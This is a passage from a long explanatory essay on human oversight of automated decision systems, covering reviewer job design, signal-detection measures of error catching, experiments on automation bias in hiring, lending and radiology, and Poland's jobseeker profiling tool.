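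Judging first mainly shows a reviewer where to look. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the caseworker would learn which 23 or so cases she and the software disagree on, but not which four of those the software got wrong. She would also have done all the work the software was supposed to save her.

A cheaper change would be to require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it. Sterz and colleagues suspect that requiring reasons only for overrides, as Allegheny County does, leads reviewers to let doubtful outputs stand. But this is a hypothesis, and nobody can say how much the change would help without a trial. Reviewers might well paste in a stock reason such as "score appears reasonable". An employer could make this harder by asking them to name the fact in the file that decided the case.

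*Planted errors* compensate for the rarity of real ones. Airports use Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener learns at once whether she caught each one. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep reviewers alert, but gives no figures for how much they improve. It also cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

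The method also makes it easier to measure how many errors a caseworker catches, because the employer already knows the right answers. If her 200 files contain only two real mistakes, it will take a very long time to learn what share of wrong outputs she rejects. If they contain 50 planted mistakes and she catches about three-quarters of them, the standard error is only six percentage points. However, planted errors must resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a claimant. Each planted error also needs an undisputed right answer, which is easier to find in baggage screening, where a gun is clearly a threat, than in casework, where experienced staff may disagree about whether a claimant has a good excuse for missing an appointment.

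*Protected time* is the measure that managers are most likely to cut. The EDPS describes social media moderators who have only seconds to judge disturbing posts that software has flagged. It also cites research, mainly from aviation, suggesting that time pressure can make automation bias worse. The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving is quick, while deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer. There is better evidence for the effects of haste than for the benefits of a few extra minutes, and Bainbridge's account of sleepy control-room operators suggests that a bored reviewer may not use the extra time.

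Finally, reviewers need *authority to override the system without penalty*. Counsellors at Polish job centres were formally allowed to override software that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Training reviewers to spot mistakes is largely wasted in such an office.

Freedom to override may not be enough either. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI system that was designed to reduce bias in one version but not in another. According to the EDPS, they were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This supports Sterz and colleagues' claim that intentions matter. But intentions may be hard to improve, since the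 employer designs the reviewer's job and reviewers tend to put the employer's interests first.

Some employers add a second reviewer. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision before making their own, it can influence them much as a score would. Two reviewers who judge separately cost more, but the EDPS notes that they are less prone to bias.

### Two studies of oversight as a job

These measures treat the reviewer rather like a detector that needs better settings. Two studies by overlapping teams, mostly in Saarbrücken and Freiburg, examine what the work is like for the reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., October 2025) reports on workshops with 12 people in four groups. Half were psychologists and half computer science students, and all had marked students' work before. Each group received 82 answers that an OpenAI model had marked,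 41 for each of two exercises. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

Most of them began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. This was close to judging first, except that they could already see the AI's marks. They found this approach inefficient and often frustrating, and on reflection they preferred to check only some of the tests, such as those with full marks, no marks, or a mark just below the pass line. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away. Another in the same group, who tried to save students from failing because of an AI error, found the work more pleasant. Reviewers who choose what to check may therefore start to favour the errors they enjoy correcting.

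Two groups left the accept and reject buttons for individual tests out of their designs and kept only a button to finish the whole task. They thought deciding on every test would tempt them back into marking. This design would at least stop people from recording approval of a test they had not read. But if nobody selected a student's test, no human would check it. Some participants wanted the AI to seem like a colleague, and one group gave it the form of a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that making the AI seem like a colleague could make reviewers more biased in its favour. They end with 12 points for designers to consider, including making the reviewer's role clear and keeping the workload bearable.

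The second study, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues' *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (October 2026), followed a real job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each tutor read anonymised conversations and commented on at least five a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

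The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons." They also did not know whether their comments helped. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them affect students, so the team used them to change the assistant only once. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had very little causal power.

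In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive comments on their own work. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had said. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best, and nearly all reported a greater sense of mastery, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. The ratings came from eight people after about three weeks of use, so they show little more than that the changes are worth trying elsewhere.

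The tutors also adapted the tools they had for oversight, much as ethnographers would expect. Before the sharing page existed, they passed anonymised conversations to one another privately, and one tutor gave the AI feedback through the messages to students.

More seriously, they had no agreed standard for what counted as a mistake. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one chat and judged the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can help people discuss a standard but cannot supply one, so someone has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision. This limits what job design can achieve. Neither study measured how many errors reviewers caught, and in the second it is hard to see how anyone could have.

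### Designing for distrust

An employer could provide all of this and still have careless or biased reviewers. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, therefore proposes institutions that do not depend on reviewers being competent and well motivated. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions.

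Laux proposes six principles for human oversight. An organisation would have to justify its use of the system in a detailed report. People in supervisory roles such as auditing would serve limited terms, so that they don't grow too close to those they supervise. Several people would take part in decisions, each institution would have a narrow mandate, and anyone harmed could go to court. Organisations would have to disclose how their oversight works, including whether it is merely symbolic and how well reviewers do in tests.

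He mainly has public bodies in mind, and distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it is made from those who correct it afterwards. Some of his principles suit the second group better. For example, rotating auditors makes sense, but a caseworker who has spent three years learning how the software goes wrong is hard to replace.

The demands for justification and published tests resemble Green's proposal that agencies, before deploying a tool, show that people can oversee it. Green is the leading critic of human oversight, but his proposal assumes that some forms of it might pass such a test. At present, a claimant or researcher usually has to show afterwards that a review was worthless. Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would need evidence before deployment and could gather it by planting errors in a trial. Reviewers are probably more alert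 in a trial than they will be six months later, so the agency would have to keep testing them.

### Cost, and the missing test of success

Opponents can object that nobody will pay for such jobs. In a hypothetical office that handles 10,000 claims a month, deciding each claim properly takes 20 minutes, or about 3,300 hours a month without software. With software and a two-minute glance at each claim, the work falls to about 330 hours. That saving disappears if reviewers have to reach their own judgement on every claim first.

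The same 330 hours would be enough for a proper review of 1,000 claims. Suppose the software gets 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong, and reviewers catch one error in ten at a glance and eight in ten with a proper review. Glancing at every claim then catches 50 errors, while properly reviewing a random tenth catches only 40. But if the office can pick 1,000 claims that contain 200 of the errors, proper review catches 160. The case for protected time therefore depends heavily on how well the office chooses what to review. Low confidence scores may help it choose, but they won't reveal mistakes the software makes confidently, so some of the 1,000 should still be picked at random. The EDPS also warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices.

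Supporters can reply that an agency should not use the tool if it cannot afford a working review. This is persuasive if the alternative is careful human decisions, but less so if it is a caseworker who gets 80 in 100 cases right. Claimants might then be better off with software that gets 95 right, even without useful review.

The second objection is that Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch. The technical standards meant to fill in the details were still being drafted when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote. They doubted that the drafters would require an experimental test of every oversight scheme, because of the expense. They suggest that the standards at least refer to the current state of research.

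Sometimes people do not even agree on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a tool that selects job candidates for interview, whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. From ten men and ten women, it picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer could reasonably accept the list, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. If she accepts it, nobody can say with confidence whether automation bias misled her.

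A single decision can rarely prove such a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked, including the time stamps on their decisions. If a log showed that someone approved 400 refusals at six seconds each, it would be fairly strong evidence of bias. Six minutes each would not prove careful review, because the files could have been open without being read.

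## Do reviewers catch errors? Evidence from experiments

Unlike time stamps, experiments can show whether a reviewer caught an error, because experimenters usually know which outputs were wrong. The results suggest that reviewers do catch errors, but often lose the benefit by rejecting correct outputs.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. She needs a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, but an office that counts only overrides can't measure either.

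Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each override 40 decisions. Since there are only two possible answers, an override corrects a wrong decision and makes a right one wrong.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 30 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 10 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 4% |
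| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.8 | 0 |
| Errors left | 80 | 132 |

Ben did no better than if he had picked 40 files at random. The software makes only 100 errors without him, so the office would have fewer errors if he didn't review its decisions. But he and Anna have the same override rate.

The sensitivity in the table comes from signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the software. The formula is

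d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Anna, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(1.1%) is about −2.29, so her d′ is about 1.8. Ben's two rates are equal, so his is zero.

Some outputs look more suspicious to a reviewer than others, and a competent reviewer finds wrong outputs more suspicious on average. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression from signals (here, wrong outputs) and the average impression from noise (correct outputs). The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, which may not hold in a real office.

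The reviewer also has a *threshold*, which is how suspicious an output must look before she overrides it. A common measure of it is c, which is minus half the sum of the two z-scores. A positive c means she is reluctant to override, and Anna's is about 1.4.

A manager who sees that Anna misses 70 errors may tell her to be more suspicious. If she lowers her threshold until she catches 80 of the 100 errors, and her sensitivity stays the same, she will also override about 160 right decisions, leaving the office with about 180 errors instead of 80. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds many errors. The lower threshold could still be worthwhile if the errors she catches do far more harm than the ones she creates. Otherwise her present threshold is close to the best one, and only better information, more time or more skill will help.

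Some oversight rules mostly move the threshold. For example, requiring written reasons only for overrides probably raises it without making anybody better at spotting mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can miss such a shift. It compares AI that makes recommendations with "hypothesis-driven" AI, which is meant to help people weigh possible answers. People using the hypothesis-driven kind kept roughly the threshold they had without AI.

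### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

In an experiment with hiring and banking professionals, the Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a game in which a lender's 100 units became 300 and the borrower chose how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would be good at the sums and who would repay. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" ones left out gender and nationality. The generic models gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better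 grades than Italians.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Hiring staff earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had repaid more. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

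*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fuller results. Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance. The applicants hiring staff picked had done 59 sums on average, compared with 61 for applicants in general. Bankers got back 109 units, compared with 108.

The AI did not improve participants' choices, although following it would usually have given better results. Bankers would have got back about 120 units by always following the generic AI and about 115 by always following the fair one. Hiring staff would have got 65 sums with the generic AI but only 61 with the fair one, which is no better than the average applicant, so they lost very little by ignoring the fair AI.

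Participants mostly ignored this AI's advice, and the other AIs' advice too. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only 55 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary for the public, reports that people were "just as likely to follow advice" whether or not the AI was fair, and concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. A reader could easily mistake this for a finding that participants did as the AI suggested.

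Even this weak influence affected which applicants were chosen. Without AI, participants slightly preferred women, choosing the woman about 54 per cent of the time when the two applicants were otherwise alike. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, choices moved towards men, but the two publications differ on how far. The 2024 paper reports discrimination against women, while the detailed analysis in the 2025 report describes less discrimination against men overall, with a clear reversal only among male participants.

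The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not help Italians. German participants tended to prefer Germans when they decided alone, and they still did with the fair AI, so their own bias continued to affect the final decisions.

Participants also misjudged the AI and their own reliance on it. Those given the generic AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair one, despite the warning. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Employers should therefore give little weight to what reviewers say about how much they rely on a system.

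Participants could use almost none of the knowledge that real operators have. They saw six facts about each applicant and could not read a CV, ask a question or ring a former employer. Knowing how to recruit people also helps little in guessing how fast a stranger can add numbers. The interview score came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. In later interviews, participants questioned whether an AI could rate an interview, and thought their own strength was judging such "soft" qualities case by case. They may be wrong about that, as the college counsellors in Meehl's time were, but this experiment could not show it. The experiment is better evidence about prejudice, which can affect a decision without any further information about the applicant.

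It also can't measure how often reviewers catch discrimination, because a reviewer who sees one pair at a time has no wrong output to catch. Choosing a man over a woman in one pair may be reasonable, and the bias appears only across hundreds of choices.

### Following the advice one already believes

One explanation for results like these is *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and disregarding it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the idea in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

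In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, 605 participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than an identical prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, replicated this result. It also found selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being evaluated, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

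That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have already been more careful than the public. The participants responded to written scenarios, so they could not investigate a case as a caseworker can. The comparison with a human expert is still useful, because some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may be trust in advice from any source.

The Joint Research Centre's evidence on selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But they also found that participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had either AI or none. In the 2025 report, they are inconsistent about nationality, writing in one place that the generic AI influenced Italians more and in another that it influenced Germans more. The experiment clearly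 shows that participants' own preferences still affected their choices, but not that the AI strengthened that effect.

It is also sometimes reasonable to trust advice because it agrees with one's own judgement. If the software disagrees with a caseworker who has spoken to the claimant, that is some evidence that the software is wrong, provided her judgement contains information about the case. A stereotype contains very little, and acting on it means she applies different thresholds to different people. She might override a doubtful refusal for a claimant who seems respectable and let an identical one stand for a claimant who does not. Her overall hit rate could still look quite good, so an employer would have to calculate it separately for each group to notice the problem.

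### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical imaging is a better test of expertise because the image contains much of what the expert needs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

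Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

These figures convert only roughly into hits and false alarms. If the suggested grade is correct, choosing any other grade is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate was about 20 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists and 18 per cent for the very experienced ones. But the scale has several grades, so a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion, which counts as a hit, and still choose another wrong grade. The hit rates were therefore at least 20 and 46 per cent. At these minimum rates, the very experienced radiologists had a d′ of about 0.8, while the inexperienced ones might have had no ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

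This is probably the best experimental evidence here that reviewers approve what the machine recommends. The participants were radiologists doing a task from their own job, rather than members of the public guessing about strangers. Unlike in a clinic, no patient's health depended on the answer. The experiment also included far more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate, though this should have made the radiologists more suspicious. Experience helped somewhat, but even the best group missed the correct grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

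### When people and machines decide together

Catching errors is not enough if the reviewer introduces others. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It examines whether people and AI do better together than either would alone, which is the hardest of Gaube and colleagues' standards to meet.

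On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text, tended to show gains. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

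That pattern fits the earlier calculation about a caseworker and better software. It also makes human review seem most useful where the software is worst, which is an awkward basis for a policy. But the experiments used technology that is now outdated, and the average covers very different tasks. Many of the experiments also gave people a fixed set of facts and no way to find out more.

A more recent analysis shows where the accuracy goes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten sets of data with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included finding lesions during colonoscopies, diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. On average, 100 cases divided as follows before anyone took advice:

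| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 56 | 13 |
| Person wrong at first | 21 | 10 |

In the 13 cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, people kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, which is hardly rubber-stamping. But in the 21 cases where the AI was right and the person wrong, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. They were stubborn in both situations, even though the AI was right more often than they were.

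Berger and colleagues use "hit" to mean following good advice, so their rates need converting to measure error detection. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, as their model assumes, reviewers rejected about ten of the 23 wrong outputs and about 14 of the 77 right ones. This gives a hit rate of 45 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 18 per cent and a d′ of about 0.8. People alone got 69 cases in 100 right, people with advice 73 or 74, and the AI alone 77. The reviewers could detect errors, but their final decisions were slightly less accurate than the AI's own.

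These results seem to contradict the mammography experiment, in which reviewers usually accepted wrong suggestions. Timing may explain some of the difference. In the deepfake and rearrest data, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they may have been slow to abandon it. A reviewer who sees the suggestion first has no earlier answer to hold on to. If this is right, making people judge first reduces how often they accept wrong suggestions partly by making them reject more correct ones.

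The ten datasets also differ in how much knowledge people could use. Dermatologists and endoscopists could draw on their training, while members of the public predicted rearrests from short descriptions of offenders. People who tried to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for the AI, and could have done much better by accepting more of its answers. Readers who judged the sentiment of book reviews were slightly more accurate than the AI, at 88 per cent against 84, so deferring to it more would not have helped them much.

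Explanations from the AI did not reliably help people tell good advice from bad either. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions with explanations, and people showed no clear general improvement. Dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, without showing people the AI's advice. If the two agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It adds substantial human work, since 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed the second person.

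The method does better overall, although it is worse at catching the AI's errors. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers in 47 per cent of disagreements, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice and stuck to their own view, but made up for this by accepting many more of the AI's right answers. On the rounded averages above, the method gets about 77 cases in 100 right, roughly the same as the AI alone. An agency mainly concerned with accuracy might reasonably prefer it, but one that wants a safeguard against the AI's mistakes might not. The method also can't correct the ten cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody looks at those again.

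Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement by combining judgements from datasets in which people had worked separately and without AI advice. A real second reviewer would know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, and might guess which answer was the machine's.

These experiments partly support Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, since a reviewer who misses half of the errors is not reliable. But the two failures he has in mind need different remedies. The inexperienced radiologists accepted too many suggestions, and needed either more skill or less exposure to them. Berger and colleagues' participants rejected too many correct suggestions, and urging them to be more sceptical would probably have made their decisions worse.

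### An experiment that could settle more of the dispute

None of these experiments let participants do the work that ethnographers think makes operators valuable, such as phoning the claimant, correcting a mistyped date, or asking the colleague who handled the last claim. Researchers who observe real offices see people doing this work but usually don't know which outputs were wrong. A convincing experiment would have to let participants do this work on cases where the researchers know the correct answers.

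An experiment could take place in a benefits office that already uses software to recommend whether to pay. The office would assign caseworkers at random to four groups. The first would decide without the software. The second would see its recommendation and the file, but nothing else. The third could also telephone people, consult colleagues and correct entries, and the fourth could do the same with twice as much time. The researchers would record the software's recommendation for every claim before a caseworker handled it, so they could work out how the software would have done alone. They could also detect caseworkers who changed an entry to get a different result, which a count of overrides would miss.

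Investigators who did not know what the software had recommended or what the caseworker had decided would then re-examine each claim. With 100 wrong recommendations in each group, the researchers could probably distinguish a hit rate of 30 per cent from one of 50, since the standard error of the difference would be about seven percentage points. If the software gets one claim in 20 wrong, each group would need about 2,000 claims. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same caseworker tend to be similar. Planting errors would reduce the number of claims needed.

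The experiment should run for at least six months so that the novelty wears off. Claimants whose caseworkers could not telephone them would lose a chance to explain themselves, so the office would have to reconsider their cases before sending any refusals. This would be expensive, but a large agency makes many more decisions every month than the experiment would cover, and it would learn whether it was wasting its reviewers' time.

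Some disagreements about fairness would remain, like the one over Laux and Ruschemeier's shortlist of job candidates. A hit rate is meaningless for claims where the investigators can't agree on the correct decision, so the researchers should report those claims separately and compare how each group of caseworkers treated different groups of claimants.

If the ethnographers are right, caseworkers who can make phone calls and correct entries should catch many more errors than those who have only the file. If critics of rubber-stamping are right, these options will make little difference, and caseworkers will accept most wrong recommendations with or without them. Those who distrust discretion would expect caseworkers to wrongly change more recommendations than they correct. Supporters of better job design would expect extra time to raise the hit rate without a similar rise in false alarms.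 If it did not, they would have to explain what else caseworkers needed.

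## What operators do in real offices, and what override records miss

People often judge human oversight by how often operators override the system, because in a working office nobody usually knows which outputs were wrong. But two reviewers who override equally often can differ greatly in how many errors they catch, and an operator who has already got the software to produce the result she wants has no need to override it. In Polish job centres, staff changed the computer's result in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Critics often cite this as a sign that staff simply ratified the results, and they may be right, but the low rate alone doesn't prove it.

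### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

When Poland's labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, more than two million people were unemployed and job centres had little to offer them. In 2011, fewer than 13 per cent had received a place on a programme such as training or subsidised work. The law gave priority to groups at particular risk, but these made up about 90 per cent of the unemployed, so counsellors largely chose for themselves whom to help. Job centres belonged to local government, so the ministry could not tell counsellors whom to choose. Instead, it proposed laws and supplied software.

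Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstruct the tool's history from internal ministry documents and interviews with 12 people who took part. By "articulation" they mean turning law into code, not the work Strauss described. From 2014 to 2019, the software put every unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in profile I, supposedly the closest to finding work, mostly got help with job placement. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes, but risked losing all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. Those in profile III, whom the ministry considered hard to employ, could get almost nothing from job centres in practice, but kept their free health insurance without having to look for work.

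The profile depended on 24 questions. The software took eight answers from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex and education. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the lists from interviewees, who might otherwise give whatever answers led to the best result.

Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant a person was harder to employ. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that a total above 22 put someone in profile II and a total above 59 in profile III. The maximum was 155. Only a man could score zero, because the software added a point for being a woman. Counsellors did not know how the points worked, and neither did the public until a court ruled in 2016 that the ministry had to disclose the rules.

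The ministry's own documents show that it chose the cut-offs to put about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. Its team tried versions of the formula on data from a pilot in 24 job centres until the shares were roughly right. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found no statistical analysis of what people needed or of their chances of finding work. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the target shares to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, which it estimated would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Someone could therefore move to another profile without any change in her life.

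The real shares were quite different from either target. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, reports 2 per cent in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. The pilot may not have resembled the country as a whole, or counsellors may have filled in the answers differently once the results counted.

The Polish government withdrew the tool in 2019 for reasons that had little to do with counsellors. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to a minister's regulation. The Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, had also found that profiling could lead to discrimination.

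### Why counsellors rarely changed the result

Officially, the counsellor made the decision. She could accept the recommended profile without giving a reason, but had to type a justification to change it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded all changes.

Published figures for how often counsellors overrode the tool vary. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a rate below 4 per cent. A 2015 ministry letter, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, gives 0.58 per cent. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote an influential report on profiling for the digital rights group Panoptykon in October 2015, later wrote in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* that early statistics showed overrides in "just under 1 in 100 cases". These figures don't really conflict, since the lower ones come from the tool's early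 days and the highest is only an upper limit. All of them mean that counsellors accepted at least 96 results in 100.

A less familiar figure in the same ministry letter is that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and a counsellor who profiled that many people and changed 0.58 per cent of the results would have changed one or two. So a large share of counsellors knew how to override the software and were willing to do so occasionally. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they thought the computer was always right, but it would make sense if they hardly ever had time to disagree.

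Counsellors had very little time. Profiling interviews in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes on average, which leaves about 20 seconds for each of the counsellor's questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. At one short-staffed office, counsellors saw 60 to 70 people a day. Many interviews took place in open-plan or shared offices, where an unemployed person might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record.

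Niklas attributes the low number of overrides mainly to lack of time, and adds that counsellors feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to correct the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Automation bias is therefore at most part of the explanation. A counsellor may think a result is silly and still accept it because another person is waiting outside.

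In *How Context Matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska criticises earlier research on over-reliance for concentrating on people's cognitive limitations. She proposes four groups of factors that affect oversight by frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish facts fit these groups fairly easily. The policy factor is that the ministry called the tool advisory but also wanted decisions to be more uniform. Caseloads and anxious managers are organisational factors, and the green warning is a technological one. Professionalism presumably includes whether counsellors saw the choice of profile as a judgement they were responsible for.

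The list is useful mainly for identifying different remedies. Training a counsellor to resist automation bias, for example, would not have given her another ten minutes per interview or removed the need to justify disagreement. But the four groups don't show how much each factor mattered, and in Poland the factors all influenced decisions in much the same direction. To separate their effects, a researcher would need offices that differed in only one respect, such as two with the same caseload whose managers took different views of overrides.

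### Changing the answers

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that counsellors also sometimes used the answers they entered to influence which profile the software recommended.

The questionnaire made this easy because its answers often did not fit. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and offered 22 answers. Neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them, although people mentioned both repeatedly. Counsellors described three ways of handling a homeless person's case. Some picked the nearest answer. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought employers didn't want someone without an address, and lack of job-seeking and self-presentation skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. Others asked further questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. The third way was to make sure the person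 ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

The first two are fairly ordinary examples of preparing inputs, since something had to be entered in the box. In the third, the counsellor had made up her mind before the software produced a result. If she then chose answers that would produce the result she wanted, she in effect overrode the software without recording an override. It would be very hard to tell from the final questionnaire alone which of the three she had done.

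A single answer could change which profile a person was given. Suppose a man has registered both because he wants help finding a job and because he needs health insurance, and his other answers come to 57 points. The questionnaire asks for one main reason. Wanting help to find a job is worth no points, while wanting insurance is worth four. On the simple total that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe, the first answer leaves him on 57, in profile II, where he can apply for training, and the second puts him on 61, in profile III, where he can apply for almost nothing. (The full formula also multiplied points by coefficients, which this example leaves out.) Because both reasons are true, the counsellor can choose the man's profile without recording anything false.

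She had similar discretion when answers were conditional. Another question asked what people were able or ready to do to improve their chances of finding work, and the options included commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. Someone might agree to this only if the pay was good. The list had no way to record that condition, so the counsellor had to decide quickly whether such a person counted as ready to commute.

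Some counsellors skipped questions they thought they could already answer, perhaps because the person had turned down jobs before, and filled in the answers themselves. The unemployed person couldn't see the screen to correct them. When a counsellor enters her first impression of someone's motivation, the software converts it into points. When she then accepts the resulting profile, she is neither checking the software nor simply obeying it, because the profile partly reflects her own impression.

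Operators' adaptations no doubt often made a clumsy system work for the person in front of them, as ethnographers tend to say, but they could also make the operators' own work easier. Niklas says that in some cases the counsellor adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. Sending a homeless man to profile III shut him out of nearly every programme. It also spared him the duty to look for work, as he may have wanted, and spared the job centre a difficult case. One counsellor told researchers that she liked profile III because she didn't have to take care of the people in it and had more time for those she could help. At her office, people in profile III might have an appointment only twice a year, while some in profile II came every week.

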